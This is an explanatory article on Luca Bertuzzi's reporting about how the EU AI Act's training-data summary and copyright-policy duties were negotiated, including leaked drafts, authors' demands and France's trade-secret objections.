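# Luca Bertuzzi's reporting on copyright and training-data transparency in the EU AI Act

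## Who is Luca Bertuzzi, and what dispute was he covering?

Luca Bertuzzi is a Brussels journalist who reported on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) while legislators were negotiating it and again when companies had to start complying with it. The Act sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. During the negotiation, legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, which, like the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. Two of those rules deal with copyright. They came out of a dispute between AI developers, who train their models on enormous collections of text, images and sound, and the authors, publishers, record labels and others who own copyright or a related right in much of that material (rightsholders). Rightsholders wanted to know what material the developers had used, but developers had commercial and legal reasons not to disclose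 it.

### Euractiv, MLex, Euronews

Bertuzzi studied at the University of Bologna and the London School of Economics, and has worked as a freelance journalist and a consultant. He became an editor at Euractiv, a news site on EU policy, in April 2021, the same month the European Commission proposed the AI Act. As technology editor he ran a team of four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to MLex's staff biography, *Luca Bertuzzi*. When negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist introduced him on his podcast as "widely regarded as the leading source of information and analysis" on the talks.

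MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, hired Bertuzzi as senior AI correspondent in early June 2024. In its hiring notice, which the trade site Talking Biz News reprinted, MLex called him "consistently ahead of the competition" on the Act. Employers usually praise new recruits, so Geist's description is better evidence of his standing. He later became MLex's chief AI correspondent. On 31 March 2026, Roush (2026) reported in *MLex's Bertuzzi departing for Euronews* that he was moving to the broadcaster Euronews as chief political correspondent. His author page there, *Luca Bertuzzi*, now lists stories on EU enlargement, import controls and children's use of social media. He therefore covered AI as a specialist at Euractiv until the Act was nearly law, and then at MLex for a little under two years.

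### Why training raises a copyright problem

Copyright gives its owner the right to authorise or forbid copying. EU law defines that right broadly, covering temporary and permanent copies, in whole or in part and by any means. Training soon involves this right, because a developer usually has to copy material into a data set, format it and process it during training and testing, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Some scholars dispute part of this. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training as such is not reproduction, because a language model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the author's expression. Even if that is right about the model, the argument does not cover the copies the developer made while assembling the data set.

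American developers defend such copying as fair use, which judges apply case by case. The EU has written exceptions instead. Its 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations, and it allows copying for that purpose under two articles. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, which rightsholders cannot forbid. Article 4 covers anyone with lawful access to the work, including commercial companies. But Article 4(3) lets rightsholders opt out of this general exception by expressly reserving the right to mine their work. Under the directive, a reservation for material on the open web should be machine-readable, such as a signal in a website's code that a crawler can detect.

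It was unclear whether Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which covers mining data for patterns, also applied to training generative AI. Rightsholders doubted that it did, and by January 2024 they had engaged legal experts to publish arguments against it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). A later study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee also found a mismatch between training practices and the directive's data-mining exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *MEPs attempt to strike a new balance between AI and copyright*. However, the AI Act ties one of its copyright duties to the Article 4 opt-out, which suggests that Article 4 is relevant to training.

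The most authoritative view so far favours the developers. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice (an adviser who proposes a solution to the judges), gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the court's first case on generative AI. He considers that training involves reproduction, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. He also thought the training questions hypothetical, and warns that he sometimes offers "a provisional view only" on them (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). If the judges agree with him, the opt-out will be the main way for rightsholders to keep lawfully accessible works out of commercial training under EU copyright law.

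### A novelist opts out

Suppose a novelist's publisher has reserved her rights with a machine-readable notice on the website that carries her book. A crawler that complies with the notice skips the page, so the system works up to that point.

Her novel also exists in other places. A pirate site may carry a copy without the opt-out, and somebody may have added the text to a data set that developers now share. If a company trains on one of those copies, she has no way of noticing, and the finished model comes with no list of the books used to train it. She can ask the chatbot about her plot, but a good answer proves little, since the model could have picked up the plot from reviews. To complain that a company ignored her opt-out, she has to show that it copied the book, and the company holds the records that would show this. If the copy came from a pirate site, she might not even need the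 opt-out, because Article 4 covers only works to which the developer had lawful access, but she would still need to know where the copy came from.

In a similar dispute in the United States, authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued Meta. In January 2025, evidence from the case showed that the company had knowingly trained its models on a library of pirated books, Fortune (2025) reported. The authors got that evidence only after suing. American procedure gives claimants wide access to the other side's documents, while courts in most EU countries allow less.

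*Like Company* shows what can happen to a claimant without such evidence. The company runs web portals in Hungary and says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because the special right of press publishers covers only the "online use" of their publications, and he does not count training as such a use. His other reason was that nobody had shown that the articles were in the training data, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). People outside Google can save Gemini's answers to their queries but have no such record of its training. Szpunar was more receptive to the questions about those answers, and was willing to presume that the chatbot had drawn on the company's articles for them.

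The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais raised the difficulty in May 2023. In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, he wrote that the opt-out "relies significantly on the public availability of training datasets", and he said this was why calls for transparency were growing.

The opt-out has other problems besides secrecy. The law firm REVERA, in *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, notes that few sites have adopted the main technical standard for reservations and that most content carries no reservation in the required form. In practice, the law then treats the lack of a reservation as permission. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, also wants standardised, machine-readable reservations, with clear criteria for when one is valid. However, Biga doubts that training is the best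 stage to protect creators, because copyright still applies to whatever the finished system produces. That would help the novelist if a chatbot reproduced her chapters, but not if the model was trained on her book against her wishes and never reproduced any of it.

### The two duties

Article 53 of the AI Act addresses this by placing two duties on providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. Both duties apply to general-purpose AI models of any size, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) notes.

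The copyright policy and the training-content summary are separate duties, and much of the later dispute makes no sense if they are confused. If a novelist has opted out, the policy should keep her book out of the training data, though the Act does not require the provider to publish the policy. The summary, which comes after the data has been chosen, should help her find out whether the policy failed. A provider could have a good policy but an uninformative summary, or describe its sources frankly after ignoring many opt-outs. Neither duty entitles her to a licence fee or a list of every work in the data. How much the summary must reveal depends on the words "sufficiently detailed", which legislators settled on after several versions, and on the template, which came later.

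### Closed talks and open drafts

An EU law of this kind begins as a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each work out a position on it. Representatives of both then negotiate a common text with the Commission in a series of closed meetings called a trilogue. Parliament and Council must each approve the result. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. The governments' ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, Parliament voted on 13 March, and the regulation is dated 13 June.

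The closed part of the negotiations mattered more than usual for the AI Act. According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the Commission's proposal did not deal specifically with the models behind chatbots, because such products became well known only in 2022, when negotiations were already under way. Much of what the Act now requires of those models therefore took shape after the public consultation on the original plan. An authors' society that relied on official publications could read the opening positions and the final text, but not the drafts in between, when a letter to a minister might still have changed a clause. Those drafts went to governments, parliamentary staff and anyone they chose to share them with.

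Bertuzzi was often among the people they chose. In his best-known leak, on Monday 22 January 2024, he put online all 892 pages of the deal's full text, which governments had received the day before. In a post quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, he wrote that "the massive public attention" to the Act had led him to "the rather unprecedented decision to publish the final text". The document's four columns showed the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement side by side, so readers could see whose wording had survived in each article. Shortly afterwards, Laura Caroli, an adviser in the Parliament, shared a cleaner, 258-page version.

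The ambassadors were due to vote eleven days after the leak. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the Act for the German chancellery, told Tech Monitor that this was "an incredibly tight schedule", especially for a country like Germany, where each ministry answers for its own field. France was pressing for a delay, according to Irish Legal News' *Text of EU's historic AI Act leaked*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that associations and campaign groups were by then reading the same text as the governments. IAPP's *European Parliament publishes final AI Act text* (2024) reported on 11 March that Parliament had published the final text, seven weeks after the leak and two days before the plenary vote.

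### What a leaked draft can prove

Bertuzzi rarely published a whole document. More often, his Euractiv articles on the Act start from a draft "seen by" the site, quote or paraphrase the key wording, compare it with the previous version, and add remarks from unnamed officials or diplomats. He kept this habit at his later employers. In December 2025, he used the phrase "MLex has learned" to report the appointment of a head of AI safety at the AI Office, in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

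A genuine draft is strong evidence of what someone in an institution had written by a certain date. Comparing two drafts shows whether a phrase was added or removed between them, but not who wanted the change, and a compromise may be abandoned within days of circulating. To learn motives, Bertuzzi has to rely on people who have sides in the negotiation. An official may hand over a draft in the hope that publicity will defeat it. Readers who do not know which government the official works for cannot allow for that, and unless the document is public they also have to trust the reporter's paraphrase.

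Readers can partly check reports based on leaks against later official statements and texts. On 15 September 2026 Bertuzzi reported a leaked Commission draft on social media restrictions for children. By the next day his Euronews article *EU moves toward restricting social media access for under-15s* (2026) could cite Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announcing the main measure. Readers can also compare a leaked AI Act draft with the published law. Wording that negotiators discarded is harder to check because often no official version ever appears, and there may never be an official record of a remark by an unnamed diplomat.

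Bertuzzi moved from Euractiv to MLex in 2024, just as the argument was turning from the text of the law to its application, and the move also changed who was likely to read his work. Euractiv was a public news site, and an article there about a draft clause reached the people it would affect while they could still lobby over it. MLex sells its reporting to customers who need to act on regulation, many of them in law firms and company legal departments, and people without a subscription generally see only a story's headline and opening paragraph. An AI developer's legal department was now more likely to read his work than a novelist was. One report he wrote for MLex, part of the *MLex Insight Series*, covers the dispute over training data alongside civil liability and explains what the rules mean "for compliance and risk management".

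## How did a duty to disclose training data enter the AI Act in 2023?

In April 2023 Euractiv, where Bertuzzi was technology editor, described an advanced draft of the European Parliament's position on the AI Act in "AI Act: MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models". Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were planning stricter rules for foundation models, the usual term in 2023 drafts for general-purpose AI models. One clause would require companies to publish a summary of their use of "training data protected under copyright law". The training-content summary required by today's Act comes from that clause.

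### Two accounts of one deal

The political groups in Parliament agreed on their text on 27 April. Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter (2023) led their Reuters report, *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, with copyright. They wrote that companies deploying tools such as ChatGPT would have to disclose "any copyrighted material used to develop their systems". The draft required only a summary of the use of protected material, which a company can provide without naming every work.

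A source who knew how the clause came about also told Reuters that MEPs had drawn it up within the previous two weeks. Some committee members had first proposed banning the use of copyrighted material to train generative AI, the source said, but then settled for transparency. If this single anonymous account is right, the disclosure duty began as a fallback for members who had wanted a ban.

Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* covers the same agreement at length but never mentions copyright. It deals with banned practices, high-risk systems, biased data and environmental records. On generative AI, it reports one significant late change, that companies would have to design and develop their models in line with EU law and fundamental rights. The omission made sense in a piece about last-minute bargaining, because Euractiv had already reported the copyright clause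 and referred readers to that earlier article. The clause was already attracting attention outside Brussels. The Verge's *Reported EU legislation to disclose AI training data could trigger copyright lawsuits* drew on both Reuters and Euractiv, and suggested that forced disclosure would supply evidence for lawsuits and give media companies leverage in negotiations.

### What the authors asked for

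On 19 April, eight days before the deal, a coalition of guilds and unions wrote to the Parliament, the Commission and the Council. The letter, Authors' Rights Initiative's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), gives 43 signatories. Reuters' *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns* (2023) reported 42, all German, with more than 140,000 members between them.

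The signatories wanted the EU to keep foundation models off the market until their providers had met a list of conditions. Two directly concerned copyright. Providers would have to give "full transparency about the training material used" and evidence of a legal basis for collecting and using it. The other, more ambitious conditions would make providers liable for everything their models generated, require them to document an adequate share of European and professional sources in the training data, bar them from also running search engines or social media, and require some of the computing to take place in Europe. As a later step, the signatories wanted legislators to clarify that the text and data mining exceptions had never allowed AI systems to replace their sources without compensation.

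Parliament's draft gave them a small part of what they asked for. It required a summary of training data instead of full transparency, and it did not require providers to show a legal basis for using copyrighted material. It also required safeguards against output that breaks EU law, a much weaker duty than liability for all output.

The dates don't settle whether the letter led to the disclosure clause. MEPs drafted the clause in the second half of April at the latest, around the time the letter arrived, and the signatories were already responding to "the latest proposals" on general-purpose AI, which they considered far too weak. The letter may have helped to keep the clause in the draft. Creators' organisations kept up the pressure once the trilogues had begun. In their *Joint statement on artificial intelligence and the draft AI Act* (2023), dated 26 September, groups representing several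 hundred thousand people complained that the law was poorly enforced and lacked adequate safeguards for works used in training.

### "Impossible to comply with"

The April wording posed a problem even for companies willing to disclose their data. To summarise their use of *copyrighted* data, they would first have to work out which of their data was copyrighted. Quintais argued on the Kluwer Copyright Blog on 9 May that nobody could do this for a modern training set. The threshold of originality is low, so copyright covers ordinary blog posts and holiday photographs as well as novels. Ownership can differ between countries. Authors don't have to register their works, so there is no complete register, and the available information about ownership is poor.

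A company that had copied a discussion forum with a million posts could describe the forum in a sentence, but it could not reliably say which posts the law protects or who owns them. Some posts would be too short or too banal to qualify for copyright, others would quote newspaper articles, and most of the writers would use pseudonyms.

Quintais called the duty impossible to meet if it required an itemised list of all or most protected works, with their owners. A looser reading might have been workable, but companies could not tell from the clause which reading applied. He blamed MEPs' haste in adding the clause without assessing its impact. He suggested requiring companies instead to make good-faith or best efforts to document the material. He thought the useful kind of transparency would give rightsholders access to the data sets so that they could opt out.

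MEPs changed the wording, but not the part he objected to. On 11 May, two committees agreed on a text that required a "sufficiently detailed" summary, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023). The version that the law firm Freshfields quotes still concerned "training data protected under copyright law", and applied without prejudice to existing copyright legislation. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new wording gave rightsholders grounds to object if a company published only a single vague sentence. But companies still had to separate protected material from the rest, now in sufficient detail.

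### The autumn deadlock

Negotiators held the first trilogue on 14 June, immediately after Parliament's vote, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2023). Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of the year, so it negotiated for the EU governments. On 17 October it circulated a paper, seen by Euractiv, on possible compromises, including one on foundation models. On 7 November, Euractiv revealed a Spanish draft of the obligations.

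That draft did contain copyright duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), which dates the draft to 5 November, lists proof of compliance with copyright law among its duties. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI and copyright* quotes the presidency's latest proposal from before the talks broke down, which was almost certainly the same document. Providers would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, along with information about their internal copyright policy. They would also have to show that they had adequate measures to keep training within EU copyright law, and in particular to respect opt-outs.

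A draft from the Council's side, a month before the final deal, dropped the phrase "protected under copyright law". Companies would therefore no longer have to work out which of their data was protected, the difficulty Quintais had described in May. The duty concerning opt-outs was also new, and it was arguably the bigger gain for rightsholders, since Parliament's clause had dealt only with disclosure.

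Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, replied the next day with criteria for identifying the most powerful models. Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models* that a technical meeting on Friday, 10 November, broke down after large EU countries asked to retract the proposed approach. France and Germany were among them, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, and the concern was for European start-ups such as the French company Mistral.

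Euractiv then obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* reproduces the opening of Euractiv's report. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* provides independent support for the leak, since it also describes the paper and dates its circulation to Saturday 18 November.

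The copyright duties were part of the package the three governments were arguing about, though copyright was not the main issue. If codes of conduct had replaced the whole package, a company that published no summary might have faced no penalty. Parliament refused to accept codes of conduct instead, and Bertuzzi (2024) wrote the following February that MEPs were united in wanting binding rules because they found it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models while smaller companies carried the regulatory burden.

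On 28 November the presidency sent the governments' ambassadors a new compromise, Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The summary clause now had its later form, including a template from the AI Office. The other copyright duty was weaker than at the beginning of the month. Providers now had only to "put in place a policy" to respect copyright law and opt-outs, rather than demonstrate adequate measures. The clause no longer required them to publish anything about that policy, although the presidency still told governments in its covering note that providers would have to. The note was either out of date or loosely worded. The clause prevailed, which helps to explain why a provider today can keep its copyright policy private.

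The decisive trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. At that point Bertuzzi was reporting mostly on the dispute still open over police use of AI, which lasted until Friday night. The deal set transparency rules for all foundation models and further duties for those that might pose a systemic risk. The training-data summary was among the rules for all models, so a company could not avoid it by arguing that its model was too weak to be dangerous.

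### All content, on a template

POLITICO published the negotiators' text of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Comparing its wording with April's shows most clearly what changed.

| Text | What providers had to publish | Material covered | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft, April 2023 | "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law" | Copyrighted material | None |
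| Parliament's position, June 2023 | "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law" | Copyrighted material | None |
| Compromise, 6 December 2023 | "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" | All training content | From the AI Office |

Under the December wording, a company can describe the forum in the earlier example without deciding which posts copyright protects, because originality, ownership and registration no longer matter for the summary. Paul Keller, in Open Future's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023), called this a clear improvement because he thought applying different standards to protected and public-domain material was unworkable. Another complaint was that "sufficiently detailed" was too vague to follow. The template dealt with this by leaving the AI Office to decide later what the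 phrase meant.

Under the April wording, a company's summary would have amounted to a statement that it had used copyrighted material. Rightsholders lost that statement in December. They gained a description of all the training data, but companies did not have to say that any of it was protected by copyright. The text also gave rightsholders no access to the data sets, though Quintais had thought they needed it.

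Another recital in the December text extended the copyright policy requirement to any provider selling a model in the EU, wherever it had trained the model. The stated aim was to stop companies from gaining an advantage by applying lower copyright standards abroad. Keller thought this was necessary but doubted whether it was legally feasible. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, also found it unclear how EU copyright law could govern copying outside the EU.

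### What Parliament conceded

The 6 December text included a recital, labelled "proposed by EP", on what "sufficiently detailed" meant. Under the recital, the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the template should be simple. A provider could list the main data collections it had used, such as large databases or archives, and explain its other sources in a narrative.

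Parliament, which had started the disclosure duty, also proposed the recital that limited it. It kept the requirement that the summary cover both pre-training and later training, but gave up asking for details about individual works. The label shows who proposed the recital but not why. Parliament's negotiators may have offered it to reassure governments that feared for their start-ups, though no published document confirms this. A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one was the only guidance in the text on how much a provider had to reveal.

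How much a novelist can learn about the use of her book in training depends on where the provider got its text. If the provider names a public data set, she can look for her book in it. She learns very little from the name of a private database, and if the provider gathered the text from thousands of small websites, she may find only a paragraph about web crawling.

The annexes to the same text required providers to keep more detailed records of their training data, covering its type and provenance, the number of data points, and how they had obtained and selected the data. The AI Office and national authorities could request this documentation, and companies building products on the model would get a similar account of the data. Writers whose work was in the training data would receive neither.

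The first published reactions from organisations that favour open access to culture and wide freedom to reuse it were positive. Keller thought that high-level descriptions should be enough for outsiders to judge whether a provider had used lawfully accessible sources. Creative Commons (2023), which publishes the open licences of that name, welcomed the end of any need to list every work. It suggested that a provider might only have to state that it used web data from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

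These two views are hard to reconcile. An author who reads "Common Crawl" in a summary might find her publisher's page in that archive, but she can't tell whether the company filtered the page out before training. Keller's hopes depended on a more informative template than the one Creative Commons had in mind.

*Recital 107* of the published Act keeps the contrast between broad scope and technical detail, but adds that the summary should help copyright holders "to exercise and enforce their rights". The December version had mentioned only greater transparency. Copyright holders can now argue that a summary too vague to help them enforce their rights fails its purpose. Under the same sentence, providers and regulators should also take account of trade secrets, whose protection France had advocated.

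Euractiv's coverage of the December talks had already mentioned trade secrets. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes Euractiv's report, based on a compromise document the site had seen, that providers would publish the summary "without prejudice of trade secrets". Those words are not in the summary clause of the 6 December text, but the clause on information for business customers contains very similar ones. Euractiv may have seen a later version, or its article may have combined the two clauses.

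### Open-source models

In the same report, Euractiv wrote that the provisional agreement applied both duties, the training-data summary and the copyright policy, to open-source models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to use and modify. In late November the presidency had only asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for these models. By 6 December the exemption was in the draft, but it did not cover the summary. The drafters had put the reference to the copyright policy in square brackets, so whether the exemption should cover that policy was apparently still in dispute.

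Keller pointed out that open-source developers commonly described their training data already, which limited the burden on them, and that the large commercial companies were the reluctant ones. He gave the example of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Such a lab would still have to publish a summary, but it would not have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators unless its model posed a systemic risk. For most open-source models, the public summary was therefore the only account of the training data that the December deal required.

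## Why did France resist the disclosure duty, and what did it obtain?

The French government thought that a public summary of training data would expose the business secrets of developers such as Mistral AI. For almost two months after the December 2023 deal, it looked for allies to reopen or reject the text. On 2 February 2024, it voted for the AI Act along with every other EU government. Bertuzzi explained how that came about in a Euractiv article the same day, "EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law".

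### The search for allies

Germany and Italy at first joined France in declining to endorse the deal. The three governments held back at a meeting of deputy ambassadors before the winter holiday because they had not seen the final text, according to Cunningham's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. Blocking such a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. These three represent almost half, so they needed one more government.

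Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January, presented the final text at a technical meeting on 24 January, two days after Bertuzzi had put it online. Most governments kept their reservations because they had not had time to study it. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the Belgians then gave them a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. The presidency refused significant changes, which might have lost it Parliament's agreement, and kept to the planned date although France tried to delay the vote. The tight timetable left time for legal polishing and limited last-minute lobbying. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council attempts to reassure other Member States* (2024), which credited Euractiv with revealing the text, reported three days before the vote that several governments had still not ruled out withholding their support.

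Germany settled the matter that week. Bertuzzi wrote that its digital minister, the liberal Volker Wissing, opposed the deal but was isolated among his coalition partners and had to drop his reservations. This fits the German government's statement, published by the economy ministry, BMWK (2024), according to which the economy and justice ministries, not Wissing's, had led the German side of the negotiations. The government also took credit for keeping the obligations on general-purpose models limited. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it chose to avoid a public dispute. Without Germany, France and Italy would have fallen short of the 35% needed to block the deal anyway.

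The French government was divided. According to Bertuzzi, the economy ministry was critical of the deal, while the culture ministry wanted to protect rightsholders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement. The interior ministry could have lost those exceptions if the deal had collapsed.

Other evidence on the culture ministry is mixed. In *European regulation on artificial intelligence*, the French Coalition for Cultural Diversity welcomed a mission that the minister, Rima Abdul Malak, had created partly to protect copyright. But Electron Libre's *IA Act*, a French trade-press article very hostile to the government's campaign, called her last speech as minister evasive and claimed that she did not support the disclosure duty. She left office in January, so Bertuzzi may have been describing her officials or her successor. A week before the vote, the French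 visual artists' society ADAGP complained in *Règlement « Intelligence artificielle »* (2024) that the government had made no clear commitments, and expressly asked France not to go back on the December provisions.

### Asking through a third party

France objected to the requirement that the summary be "publicly available". COMMUNIA, relying on a report in Le Monde, described the alternative, in which a third party would collect rightsholders' requests and pass them to the technology companies. A French government source told the newspaper of a concern about "recettes de fabrication" (manufacturing recipes).

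This argument has some merit. Developers use broadly similar methods, so a company can give its model an advantage through its choice of data, including how it filters the data and in what proportions it mixes the sources. A company that found a good mixture by trial and error would lose part of its lead if the mixture were published for rivals to read. A start-up has far less money for computing than Google, and so has fewer other advantages.

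Developers also have a motive for secrecy besides protecting trade secrets, since naming their sources helps people who may want to sue them. Taylor Wessing (2024) recalled an early argument that documentation duties therefore put "a mark on the back" of the developer. France reportedly based its case on trade secrets, an argument that is easier to defend in public.

The French plan might even have suited the novelist who opted out. She could have asked the company to look up her own book, whereas a public summary may list only the large collections the company used. But the reports of the proposal do not specify whether companies would have had to answer such requests, or whether anyone would have checked the answers.

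In *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, Mangin reported a somewhat different French interest: the text might allow for paying cultural-sector players whose data trained the models, without making this "entirely public". The presidency's summary of the copyright rules, sent to the ambassadors that week, does not mention such payments.

### Ingredients and recipes

COMMUNIA replied on 30 January, three days before the vote. It argued that the draft had already dealt with the problem France was trying to solve, because the summary had to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. It compared the summary to the list of ingredients that Coca-Cola prints on every bottle sold in the EU while keeping its recipe secret.

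The Coca-Cola comparison is good, but it also slightly supports France's position. The label keeps the part of the recipe that people are curious about secret by listing it only as "natural flavourings". A training-content summary could similarly put millions of websites under one general description. Whether COMMUNIA's answer also satisfies rightsholders therefore depends on how detailed a breakdown the template requires.

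COMMUNIA also objected to letting only rightsholders request the information, because it thought they would use it mainly as leverage in negotiations with developers. Researchers and policymakers, who need to know what a model was trained on to understand its behaviour, would get nothing. COMMUNIA also argued that a mediator would struggle to handle the requests, since everyone who publishes on the internet is a rightsholder. It assumed that the AI Office would be the mediator, though its account of the French proposal mentions only "a third party".

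The point about researchers is the strongest because it holds even if a mediator works perfectly. The point about numbers is weaker because a searchable index could answer many routine requests automatically, although it would have trouble with cropped photographs or translated texts.

COMMUNIA and the artists' societies were on the same side for a few weeks. Both wanted publication, but the societies wanted it for enforcement and payment, while COMMUNIA had other reasons.

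### When trade secrets entered the recital

COMMUNIA quoted the draft's contrast between broad scope and technical detail to show that it already addressed trade secrets. It missed its best evidence, which was that the text Bertuzzi had leaked eight days earlier explicitly addressed trade secrets in the same sentence.

Negotiators added the reference to trade secrets between 6 December and 21 January. The recital on the summary has no such reference in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, but the draft of 21 January includes it. That draft leaked the next day and is available as the law firm Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024).

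| Version of the recital | Trade secrets | Level of detail | Rightsholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | No mention | "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" | No mention of enforcing rights |
| 21 January 2024 | "due account" of trade secrets and confidential business information | "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" | Summary should help them "exercise and enforce their rights" |
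| Recital 107, final Act | As in January | As in January | As in January |

In the new recital, developers gained the reference to trade secrets and the word "generally", but rightsholders gained the stated purpose, so it is hard to treat the redrafting simply as a French victory. The recital refers to "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders", so others may also have a claim to the information, as COMMUNIA wanted.

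Two other recitals in the January draft are relevant to the French complaint. One calls for simplified ways for smaller companies, including start-ups, to comply, without prejudice to copyright law. The other directs the AI Office to monitor whether providers have met their copyright duties without going through the training data work by work. The novelist would therefore get a public summary, but no official would check whether her book was in the data. The draft also settled the question about open-source models left open on 6 December. Their developers would need both a summary and a copyright policy, because releasing a model does not necessarily reveal the data used to train it.

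An earlier article by Bertuzzi complicates the dating. Shortly after the December deal, he wrote in the journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that all general-purpose models would need a detailed summary of their training data "without prejudice of trade secrets". The page is undated, but he describes the deal as just agreed and expects a final text in late January, so he almost certainly wrote it in December. Because he was an editor at Euractiv, the article does not independently confirm Euractiv's report on the deal, which used the same phrase. Trade-secret wording for the summary may already have been circulating, or he may have carried the phrase over from the clause on business customers.

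If the summary were "without prejudice" to trade secrets, a company could argue that it need not disclose anything that qualified as one. Taking "due account" of trade secrets requires somebody to weigh secrecy against the purpose of the summary, so a trade secret may still have to be disclosed. After the February vote, *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU Member States* (Banks, 2024), an article for an Irish music rights organisation, still used "without prejudice" when describing the summary duty.

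### Did France win the wording?

Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that France had "ensured that business secrecy was included in a recital" and had obtained regular updates of the threshold above which a model may pose a systemic risk. The French economy ministry told the agency that its position had become favourable "because we have been heard".

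Bertuzzi's account suggests smaller concessions. He wrote that governments had tried informally to influence the text during the technical work on the preamble, but that there was little room for concessions because the operative parts were "locked". The two reports are compatible because recitals belong to the preamble, which negotiators were still redrafting in January to match the articles. France could therefore have won a phrase there without changing the duty itself. No published draft identifies who asked for the phrase. The January draft marks the recital as coming from "GSC", the Council's General Secretariat, but the neighbouring recitals carry the same mark, so it doesn't help establish whether France requested the phrase.

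The dates rule out reading Agence Europe's report to mean that France got these changes in the last days in exchange for its vote. The trade-secret phrase was in the text by 21 January, before COMMUNIA replied to Le Monde's report of French discontent. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the presidency's note of 26 January, has the recital in the same words and also mentions a duty on the Commission to adapt the threshold as technology develops. France had both of the reported gains in writing a week before the vote and was still unhappy. Its actual proposal, to replace publication with requests through a third party, failed completely.

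### "With strict conditions"

On the morning of the vote, an unnamed EU diplomat said France was backing the law subject to strict conditions, including a balance between transparency and business secrecy (Insurance Journal, 2024). After the vote, the Reuters correspondent Foo wrote that France had dropped its opposition "after securing strict conditions", but the think tank Open Future wrote in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) that France had "backed down" on copyright transparency and the systemic-risk threshold.

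Bertuzzi listed France's conditions under the heading of implementation, and they did concern later decisions. France wanted the Commission to apply the Act without hampering competitive European models, to protect trade secrets, to avoid overburdening companies with high-risk obligations, and to reassess how it identified models with systemic risk. In *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, written for the Italian agency ANSA, Briganti also concluded that France had postponed its doubts to the implementation phase.

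France got a written promise. In its *Statement of the Commission* (2024), issued on the day of the vote, the European Commission presented the template as a way to balance trade secrets against the ability of copyright holders and others to enforce their rights. The template was already in the Act, but the Commission added that the AI Office should provide detailed guidance on the duty. Table.Media reported that Germany and France had specifically asked the Commission to address practical questions of this kind. Within days the Commission had also set up an expert group of national officials, which was expected to discuss trade secrets and copyright, among other subjects, as Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews.

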